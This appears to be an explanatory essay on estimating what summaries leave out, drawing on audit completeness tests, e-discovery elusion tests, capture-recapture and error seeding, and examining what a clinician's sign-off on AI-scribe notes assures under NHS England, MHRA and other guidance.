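Company accounts can list debts that don't exist or leave out debts that do. *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard for audits of American public companies, treats these as separate questions. *Existence* means the recorded assets and liabilities are real and the recorded transactions took place. *Completeness* means the financial statements include every transaction and account they should.

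Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test existence, they pick ledger entries and look for the invoice or delivery record behind each one, much as a reader follows a pointer from a summary to its source. To test completeness, they start with the documents and look for the matching ledger entries. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and so has to sample from something that includes the omitted items. To find missing sales, for example, an auditor can sample shipping documents and check that the ledger records a sale for each.

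A company can look healthier by leaving out debts, so auditors often search specifically for unrecorded liabilities. Suppose a factory receives $40,000 of steel in December but leaves the bill out of that year's accounts. Nothing in the ledger points to the debt, but the factory still owes the money. When it pays in January, an auditor can see from the delivery record that the steel arrived in December.

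McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a textbook chapter, includes this check of large purchases and payments just after the year end. Auditors may also go through unmatched orders, delivery records and invoices, and ask managers how they catch late bills. They may also write to suppliers, including some with a zero balance in the company's ledger, because a supplier's balance will be zero if the company left out that supplier's only bill.

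A clinic could likewise find omissions by looking at what happened later. If a pharmacist records a penicillin allergy a month after the consultation about the cough, someone could check the transcript to see whether the patient had already mentioned it. This would find only omissions that later came to light, but it would take little reading.

Some omissions leave no documents. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, 1986 guidance that no longer applies, warned that auditors of businesses that take mostly cash, such as casinos, may struggle to limit the risk of unrecorded revenue unless they can rely on the company's own controls. Similarly, if an AI scribe's microphone doesn't pick up the patient's remark about penicillin, comparing the note with the transcript will not reveal the omission, because the transcript lacks the remark too.

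### Reading a sample of what the summaries left out

In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of documents, so its lawyers use keyword searches or software to find the relevant ones. To estimate how many they missed, they can use an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the documents they set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant.

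In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the plaintiffs asked that a drug company check a random sample of the documents its keyword search did not return. The company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of what it would be. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs, reasoning that the search would certainly miss some relevant documents and that a random sample would show how many.

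The same test works on summaries. Suppose 20 AI summaries of long hospital records cover 400 relevant passages and leave out 10,000 others. A doctor reads a random 300 of the 10,000 and finds none that belonged in a summary. If 1% of the excluded passages did belong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. So the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the excluded passages, or 100, belonged in the summaries. When a sample contains nothing relevant, the 95% upper limit on the share of relevant passages is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

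At five seconds a passage, this takes 25 minutes, compared with about 14 hours to read all 10,000. But 100 missing passages could be a serious problem. The summaries would cover only 400 of the 500 relevant passages, a recall of 80%, and each summary would omit five on average.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers not to assume that a 3% elusion rate means 97% recall. In their example, a review of a million documents finds 55,000 relevant ones and discards 900,000 documents, 5% of which are relevant. The review therefore misses 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 55%.

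The hospital can get a stricter guarantee by reading more, provided that the doctor still finds nothing relevant:

| Relevant passages the hospital wants to rule out, among 10,000 | Passages to read | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | about 300 | 25 minutes |
| 10 or more | about 2,600 | 3.6 hours |
| Even one | 9,500 | 13.2 hours |

Sampling therefore makes it easy to estimate a rate, but it saves hardly any work for someone who needs to know that nothing is missing.

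If the doctor finds three relevant passages in the sample of 300, the hospital can estimate that there are about 100 among the 10,000, although the true number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 290. Auditors scale up accounting errors in the same way. In an example from the PCAOB standard, an auditor who finds overstatements of $3,000 in a twentieth of the items projects $60,000 for the whole account.

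### Omissions outside the discard pile

An elusion test can be very misleading if the search also lost relevant documents outside the pile that the lawyers sample. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a case from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents from an archive on opioids, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the documents most likely to be relevant. When they stopped, a sample of the documents that the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%.

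An expert also coded a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified them. By this measure, the team had found only 64% of the relevant documents. The sample contained just 73 relevant documents, so the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the difference. The elusion test covered only documents the reviewers hadn't read, so it missed the relevant ones they had read and wrongly rejected.

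ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows with invented numbers how large this effect can be:

| What happened to the documents | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed them | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

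Someone who sampled only the unreviewed documents, and trusted the reviewers about the rest, would calculate a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes that reviewers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents they marked irrelevant, which is a lot, and its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. But ACEDS cites real evidence from a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran and colleagues, in which elusion-based estimates overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances.

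The three sample sizes come from a 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). An expert judges all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. Under the order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove the review was adequate, because it also matters whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the other side already has.

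Fox and colleagues' fact-list pipeline can also lose a fact at more than one stage. A clinic would do better to sample passages from the whole transcript than only from the parts that produced no entry on the list, because the narrower sample would miss facts that the pipeline listed but then graded as unimportant or wrongly marked as present. A reviewer could decide whether each passage belongs in the note before reading the note to look for it. Reading the note first might influence the reviewer's idea of what matters, as the descriptions of bicycles did in the experiment described earlier.

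All of this assumes the reviewer recognises an important fact when shown one, which even experts do imperfectly. When the Redgrave researchers showed their expert an AI tool's reasons for disagreeing with him, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. Either he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents or, as Cameron points out, the AI's reasoning was persuasive but wrong.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

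Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked. This method, *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the number of missing facts, using two reviewers in place of the two catches.

Suppose two reviewers separately compare a batch of notes with the transcripts. Anna finds 12 missing facts, Ben finds 10, and 6 of these are on both lists. Ben has therefore found half of Anna's 12. If he also found half of all the missing facts, there must be about 20:

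total ≈ (Anna's facts × Ben's facts) / shared facts = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different facts, so about 4 remain unfound.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. A 95% interval for the total runs from 16, the number already found, to about 25. If Anna and Ben had found seven of the same facts instead of six, the formula would give two unfound facts, and if they had found five of the same facts, it would give seven.

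The formula also assumes that every missing fact is equally easy to find, but both reviewers will probably notice a missing allergy and both may overlook the pigeon loft. Suppose 30 facts are missing, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of 20 routine ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 10 unusual ones. On average, each reviewer will find 13 facts, and about 7.3 of these will be found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 23 instead of 30. The large overlap makes the reviewers look thorough, but they have mostly found the same easy omissions. Two language models with similar training might overlook even more of the same facts than two doctors would.

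Disagreement about what belongs in a note has the opposite effect. Suppose four of the facts on Anna's list were trivial and Ben rightly ignored them. Removing them lowers the estimated total from 20 to about 13, and the estimated number that both reviewers missed from four to about one. The reviewers should therefore work from a written inclusion criterion, and someone should remove facts that don't meet it before doing the calculation.

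Software engineers have tried the method on inspections, in which several people read a document or program and list its defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) compared the estimates with the actual numbers of defects. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. But with too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. This is discouraging for a clinic with only two reviewers, though even a low estimate can show that a batch needs more checking.

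Capture-recapture takes more time than an elusion test because two people have to search the same material. At five seconds a passage, two full readings of the hospital's 10,400 passages would take about 29 hours. The reviewers don't have to read everything, since the formula allows for what each of them misses, but if both skip the nurses' entries, the estimate will leave out any facts that appear only there. In an audit such as Asgari and colleagues', two doctors already check every note, so keeping a separate list for each doctor could produce the estimate with almost no extra work.

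### Planting omissions as a routine test

A clinic can also measure directly how many omissions its reviewers catch by planting some. The planted-error experiments described earlier were one-off tests, but a clinic could plant omissions continually, a practice known as *seeding*. Airports do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to check that staff notice them.

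Suppose a clinic deletes one important fact from each of 50 notes and mixes these notes with the rest. Its reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted omissions, or 60%, and also report 24 real ones. If they catch real omissions at the same rate, there were about 24 / 0.6 = 40 real omissions, and the reviewers missed about 16 of them. Allowing for chance in the catch rate alone, the total could be from about 32 to 52.

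Planted omissions may well be easier to find than real ones. The simplest way to plant one is to delete a fact from a finished note, so every planted omission is a fact that the software had included. The facts it left out are likely to include more unusual ones. A clumsy deletion can also be easy to spot. If the reviewers caught 60% of planted omissions but only 30% of real ones, their 24 real findings would imply 80 real omissions, with 56 undetected instead of the 16 implied by the 60% rate.

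Some planted omissions are harder to find than real ones, for example when the clinic deletes the main statement of a fact but leaves a brief mention elsewhere. A better test would reuse drafts in which a careful audit had already found real omissions. Those omissions would still tend to be the easier ones to find, because the audit had caught them.

Seeding takes little of the reviewers' time, since they are reading notes anyway, but someone has to prepare the flawed copies and keep them out of patients' records. The clinic also needs enough planted omissions to estimate the catch rate usefully. If it plants one in every 50 notes and produces 1,000 notes a month, a measured catch rate of 60% will have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points after one month and 9 after six. The clinic should track false alarms too.

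### Why a low rate doesn't clear a particular note

In the example of 20 summaries, the doctor's sample of 300 included only 3% of the excluded passages. If one patient's record mentioned a penicillin allergy that the summary left out, there was a 97% chance that the doctor never saw the remark. The hospital could still say that its summaries left out an average of at most about five relevant passages each. But one summary might have left out none and another might have left out 20, and a doctor using a summary could not tell which kind it was.

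Capture-recapture fails more obviously on a single short note. If Anna finds one omission and Ben finds none, the formula requires dividing by zero. Seeding estimates the chance that reviewers would catch an omission in a given note, but it doesn't show whether the note has one.

An auditor can use a sample to support an opinion about one company because a company's ledger is a large batch of transactions and because errors in money add up. The PCAOB standard gives the example of a $1 million account in which the auditor can tolerate errors of up to $50,000. If the auditor projects errors of $10,000 from the sample, the auditor can be reasonably comfortable. Errors in a summary of a medical record can't be totaled this way, because getting everything else right doesn't help a patient whose severe reaction to penicillin was left out.

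The PCAOB has auditors check any item that could by itself contain an error too large to tolerate, and sample only from the rest. A clinic could likewise check every note for missing allergies and current medicines, and use sampling to estimate how often its notes leave out anything else.

### Applying the estimates to AI summaries

Lawyers developed their tests for software that sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant, but the same software now also writes summaries and chronologies. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, criticises a mock judge for approving AI review on the basis of recall and precision, which don't show whether the AI's summaries are faithful. The Redgrave study did not test summaries either. Cameron sees no clear way to run a similar study on a chronology, because there is no answer key of yes-or-no labels to compare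 it with.

This is too pessimistic about omissions. A reviewer can take a random email from the case and ask whether the chronology should have included it, without needing an answer key for the whole chronology. A few hundred yes-or-no answers give a rate. But Cameron is right that this wouldn't show whether the chronology is wrong about the emails it did include.

Of the checkers described earlier, CARE comes closest to this approach, because Bedi and colleagues used labelled documents to limit the average share of omissions it misses. But they needed labels for every omission in those documents, whereas an elusion test needs labels only for a sample.

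An elusion test could also help estimate how many omissions Lin and colleagues' detector misses, which they lacked the resources to measure. An average record has about 480 sentences outside the top 100 that the detector checks, so 21 records would provide roughly 10,000 unchecked sentences. Clinicians could judge a random 300 of them in five hours, even at a minute each. They would also need to sample from the top 100, because the detector can rank a missing fact highly and still wrongly classify it as covered by the summary.

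## What a reviewer's signature can and cannot assure

A doctor who opens a colleague's AI-written note will usually find a signature on it but no estimate of how much such notes leave out. *Sign-off* is a named person's approval of a text, which others treat as evidence that the text is fit for use. Health authorities in several countries rely on sign-off as a safeguard for AI scribes, but they differ on whether the signer is responsible only for the note's accuracy or also for its completeness.

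### What health authorities ask of the signer

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of an AI scribe accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. The user must check the notes every time, and soon enough for "a meaningful review". NHS England also suggests ending letters with a statement that a professional has reviewed the letter and takes responsibility for its content.

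None of this mentions completeness. The nearest equivalent is the advice on storage, which says the clinic may delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as "accurate and adequate for its purposes". A note that omits a penicillin allergy is hardly adequate, so the signer presumably vouches for some completeness, but has no written criterion for it.

Deleting the recording also removes the evidence needed to find an omission later. Patients in the UK have a right to ask for incomplete data to be corrected, but if a patient insists a month later that she mentioned penicillin, the clinic will have only her word and the doctor's memory. Privacy is a good reason not to keep recordings indefinitely, but NHS England lets clinics keep them longer to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy.

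NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for organisations that buy scribes, gives omissions more attention. It lists missing critical information as a clinical hazard and automation bias as a risk. It advises buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on error and omission rates, and to keep auditing the notes after they start using the product.

Suppliers can apply to join a national registry, which had 30 members in October 2026. According to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, they submit evidence of benefit in the NHS, a document on performance and monitoring, and a video of the product in use. The public notice sets no maximum omission rate, though suppliers must also follow a separate application pack. NHS staff make only "preliminary completion checks" on the paperwork. NHS England's *Ambient Voice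 Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves all assurance to the local organisation.

UK regulation of these products also refers to the clinician's review. In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), under which software that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but software that saves transcripts without review and orders tests by itself is. The MHRA's formal reason is that summarising has no medical purpose, but its description of the exempt summarisers includes a clinician's review. In a letter published the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA told hospital boards that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output.

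Some doctors objected to the MHRA decision. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that when an AI scribe omits something relevant, more of the responsibility will now fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

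Regulators and professional bodies often explicitly ask clinicians to check for completeness. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) asks them to look for hallucinations and for "over-summarisation and missing information", ideally as soon as the consultation ends. In New South Wales, HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025) requires a check for accuracy and completeness every time and adds, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." *Advice to the Profession*, from Ontario's medical regulator, CPSO, also names both. But the Australian national regulator's rule, as HealthTimes quotes it, is to check "accuracy and relevance", with no mention of completeness.

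For Medicare, the American public insurance programme, a signature mainly authenticates the record. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that this has explicitly covered records transcribed by AI since a July 2025 update. The same principle already applied to human scribes. Noridian, a company that administers Medicare claims, says in *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* that a doctor who signs a scribe's note affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided".

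| Authority | Accuracy | Completeness | Checking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Yes | Only through "adequate for its purposes" | Every note, in time for a meaningful review |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Yes | Yes | Every summary, ideally straight after the consultation |
| HPCA, New South Wales | Yes | Yes | Every time |
| CPSO, Ontario | Yes | Yes | All AI-generated information |
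| Noridian, US Medicare | Not named | Only through "adequately documents" | A signature |

NHS England, the Australian Commission and the Ontario regulator all tell doctors to check that the note is complete, but they don't specify whether to compare it with the transcript or only with memory. A doctor who reads the note once and a doctor who rereads the whole transcript can both sign it, and the next reader can't tell from the signature which check was done.

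### What American lawyers certify

Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a lawyer who signs a disclosure in a federal civil case certifies that it is "complete and correct" to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry".

The certificate covers a limited set of disclosures, such as the witnesses and documents that a party may use to support its own case. The party's lawyers decide what they may use, so they are well placed to know whether the list is complete. Courts can punish them if it isn't. Two lawyers appealed after a district court sanctioned them for certifying disclosures that left out evidence, and Judge Edward C. Prado wrote an opinion in the appeal.

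The rule sets a different standard when a lawyer responds to the other side's requests, which may mean searching millions of documents. According to the official note quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, the signature means the lawyer has made "a reasonable effort" to see that the client handed over everything the request covers. McConnell (2019), who writes from the defence side, calls a demand to certify the whole search as complete "both an insult and a departure from the Rules".

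American lawyers vouch that a list is complete when it is short and they control what goes on it. When the source is large, they vouch for their effort instead. Doctors in New South Wales and Ontario have to check every note for completeness, however long the consultation.

### Who signs, and what they know

A doctor who has just seen the patient has the best chance of noticing an omission. If the scribe drops a penicillin allergy, the doctor may remember hearing about it. Memory also exposes some fabrications. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes they audited had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call would know that no examination took place, but a colleague who read only the note would have no reason to doubt it.

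But remembering the consultation can also make an omission harder to notice. In notes from 22 consultations, one of the scribes left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient. In one of these, the doctor had said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but not the diagnosis. A doctor who remembers the diagnosis may read the advice without noticing that the note never gives the reason for it. This is a guess, since Fox and colleagues did not test what clinicians catch when they sign notes.

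A doctor's memory of a visit also fades. CGS Medicare (2025), another company that handles Medicare claims, reminds doctors to document care when they provide it and to make late entries only occasionally. Hospital work often makes this difficult. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten first-year doctors in Ireland who had tried a scribe on simulated ward rounds. One said that it could be afternoon before they finished writing up the morning's round. A scribe could help because its drafts are ready while the doctor still remembers the patients, but only if the doctor reads them then.

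Another doctor suggested that one intern could check and print the AI notes for everyone, which would free the others for urgent jobs. But the intern might sign notes about patients they had barely seen, and would have a lot to read. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 15 notes from a ward round would take about 68 minutes, although ward notes may be shorter than those in the simulations.

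A doctor who signs a discharge summary often has the full record but has not read it, and may have met the patient only on the last day. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that senior doctors have raised concerns about discharge-summary software that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital is piloting. If a summary points to the source of each claim in the record, the doctor can check every claim within minutes. The signature can then be good evidence that the summary is accurate, but it adds almost no evidence that the summary is complete, because nobody has looked at the parts of the record that it leaves out.

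Some signers see only the text, such as a colleague who approves a backlog of notes after the clinic has deleted the recordings, or a manager who approves the minutes of a meeting they missed. They may notice a missing allergy line or a plan that doesn't fit the diagnosis, but not the missing mention of pigeons or the invented dose of amlodipine. Their signature shows that the text looks normal to someone who knows what such texts usually contain.

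### A thousand signed summaries

Suppose a hospital's software writes 1,000 summaries, of which 250 have an omission and 20 have a fabrication. One reviewer reads each summary and corrects a third of those with omissions and a third of those with fabrications.

| | Before review | Corrected | Still flawed when signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission | 250 | 83 | 167 |
| Summaries with a fabrication | 20 | 7 | 13 |

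The signed summaries with an omission outnumber those with a fabrication by more than twelve to one, even though the reviewer catches the same share of each. The reviewer would have to catch about 95% of omissions to bring them down to 13, the number for fabrications.

The 250 and the 20 are scaled up from the omissions and hallucinations that doctors reported in Grolleau and colleagues' hospital pilot, and may be too low. The catch rate of a third is roughly what Biro and colleagues found for replies to patients' messages. Nobody has measured both the number of errors and the catch rate in the same hospital.

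The result depends heavily on what counts as a fabrication. The count of 20 summaries with hallucinations excludes the inaccuracies that the pilot's doctors reported in 20% of the summaries. If all of those inaccuracies contradicted the record, and none appeared in a summary with a hallucination, 220 of the 1,000 summaries would contain a fabrication and 147 would still have one after review. Omissions would then be only slightly more common than fabrications.

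Fabrications are also more likely than omissions to be serious. If omissions and fabrications were major as often as in Asgari and colleagues' experiments, and each flawed summary had one error, about 28 signed summaries would contain a major omission and six a major fabrication. That ratio is much smaller than the one for all errors, but omissions would still be the larger problem.

Some reviewers would catch more or less than a third of each type of error. The next table uses invented catch rates to show how results for the same 1,000 summaries might differ depending on who reviews and signs them.

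| Signer | Omissions caught | Summaries left with an omission | Fabrications caught | Summaries left with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was present and signs at once | 60% | 100 | 60% | 8 |
| Has the record but only follows the pointers | 10% | 225 | 80% | 4 |
| Sees only the text | 10% | 225 | 10% | 18 |

The doctor who follows the pointers leaves the fewest fabrications, but as many omissions as someone with no access to the record. A hospital that tested only for fabrications would conclude that this doctor's reviews were the best of the three.

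### Why edit counts miss omissions

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors edit AI drafts rather than approve them unchanged. A low edit rate could equally mean that the drafts are good or that doctors aren't reading them.

If the reviewer of the 1,000 summaries edited only to correct errors, and no summary had both an omission and a fabrication, they would approve about 910 unchanged. The hospital could report that doctors accepted 91% of drafts as written, even though about 180 of those 910, or one in five, would still contain an omission or a fabrication.

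Edit counts can't show whether the scribe is good or the reviewers are poor, either. Suppose a second hospital uses a worse scribe, which leaves something out of 500 of its 1,000 summaries, and its reviewers catch only a sixth of those 500. They will also correct about 83 summaries, so the two hospitals' edit counts for omissions will match, but the second hospital will have signed 417 incomplete summaries and the first 167.

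A high edit count is not reassuring either, because doctors can edit a draft without fixing its error, as some of Biro and colleagues' doctors did. Their edits may also change the style of a note or delete a fact that belonged there. *For the record* describes studies in which notes grew longer after clinics adopted scribes, while clinicians typed a smaller share of the text. This could mean that the drafts had improved, that doctors had become less careful, or that the software is wordy.

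Reviewers' edits show some of the errors they caught and can help a supplier fix common faults. To learn what reviewers missed, a hospital has to check the notes for errors after sign-off or plant some errors before review.

### The case for sign-off

Sign-off makes a particular person responsible for the note. Other staff know whom to ask about it, and the signer has a reason to read it carefully. The CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal cases, warns that a patient harmed by an error in an unreviewed entry may complain to the doctor's regulator or sue. If nobody had to sign, software errors might enter the record with nobody responsible for correcting them.

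Being responsible for an omission doesn't make it easier to see. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a doctor to spend six minutes on a note instead of three, but the doctor still won't have time to reread every transcript. Doctors also can't repair the scribe software. When it drops the diagnosis from many notes, each doctor can correct only their own, and the supplier is better placed to find the cause. NHS England advises buyers to set out the supplier's liability in the contract, but warns that the NHS organisation may still be liable to the patient.

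Even poor reviews have some value. In the example of 1,000 summaries, the reviewer corrected 90, and some of those corrections might prevent serious harm. Review can work far better when mistakes are easy to see, as with the speech-recognition notes described earlier, where errors fell sharply after people reviewed them.

Defenders of sign-off can also point out that doctors and nurses have always signed incomplete notes. *For the record* cites a finding that nurses did not record 50.5% of the patient problems and 20.8% of the interventions they discussed aloud. Some of these may not have needed recording, but it would be unfair to hold AI notes to a standard of completeness that handwritten notes don't meet. The useful comparison is between a signed AI note and the note the same doctor would otherwise have written.

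This is a good reason to keep using scribes if their signed notes are at least as complete as the alternative, but it doesn't make a signature better evidence of completeness. The gaps may also arise differently. A doctor writing a note from scratch has to go back over the consultation and decide what to include, while a doctor editing a draft can skip that step and judge only what the software chose.

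Sign-off is worth keeping because it assigns responsibility and catches some errors. Other people also infer from it that someone has checked that nothing important is missing, but that inference is weak.

### Statements a signer could truthfully make

A signer could describe the check they made instead of vouching for the whole note. American lawyers already do something similar when they certify that they made a reasonable effort, but a doctor's statement should also say what the effort involved, because the next reader needs to know whether it included the transcript.

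| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "I saw this patient and read the note within 15 minutes. I noticed nothing missing." | The times of the consultation and of the review |
| "I compared every claim with the linked passage in the record." | Working pointers and a log of the passages opened |
| "I checked the conversation for allergies, current medicines, diagnosis and follow-up, and the note records them correctly." | A written list of required items, with a passage for each or an entry of "not discussed" |
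| "I read the whole transcript and found nothing else that our criterion requires." | The transcript, a written inclusion criterion and a plausible reading time |
| "I read this summary but did not compare it with the record." | Only that the signer opened the summary |

Many doctors could make the first statement today. A colleague can learn from it that the signer had a fresh memory of the visit, which is useful, but it is evidence of what the doctor noticed, not of what was there. The second statement supports the note's accuracy, provided that nothing elsewhere in the record overrides a linked passage, but it gives no assurance about omissions.

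The third probably gives a busy clinic the most assurance for the time it takes. It certifies completeness only for a short list agreed in advance, as lawyers do with their disclosures. For the woman with the cough, it would guarantee that somebody had looked for an allergy. It would not cover the pigeon loft, and a colleague who read the statement would know that.

Software could help with this check. The MHRA's examples of software that is not a medical device include a product that organises a consultation into lists, with reminders about "potentially missing data". A reminder that the medication list lacks a drug the patient mentioned would probably fit that description. Suppliers would have to be careful about prompts that go beyond the conversation, such as advice to ask about contact with birds. NHS England wants safeguards against users getting a scribe to suggest diagnoses or identify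 missing parts of a consultation, especially if the product isn't registered as a device.

Only the fourth statement covers the whole source, and checking it takes a long time. At five seconds a sentence, a doctor needs about nine minutes to read a transcript of 110 sentences, or about three hours a day for 20 consultations. A clinic might reserve it for its riskiest notes. The doctor could still misjudge a sentence, so the statement should be about what the doctor found.

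None of these statements gives the reader a rate of omissions. No individual signer can provide one, but the hospital could. Suppose its auditors compared a random sample of 300 signed summaries with their sources and found important omissions in 50. The hospital could then attach a notice that about 17% of its signed summaries leave out something important, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. It would need to keep the sources until the audit was done, and to measure how many omissions its auditors miss.

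Doctors could end up signing longer statements without reading them. Software could reduce this risk by recording what it can, such as the time of the review and the passages opened, so that doctors confirm only their own judgments. A log can't prove that a doctor paid attention to an open passage, but it can show that a doctor who claims to have read a 110-sentence transcript had it open for only 20 seconds.

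A hospital's lawyers might worry that a statement such as "I did not compare it with the record" would look like an admission of negligence, and a careless doctor might use it as an excuse. The rules could hold the signer responsible for the note, whatever checks they had made, and use the statement only to show the next doctor what still needs checking. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin could then see that nobody had compared the summary with the record, and ask the patient about allergies.
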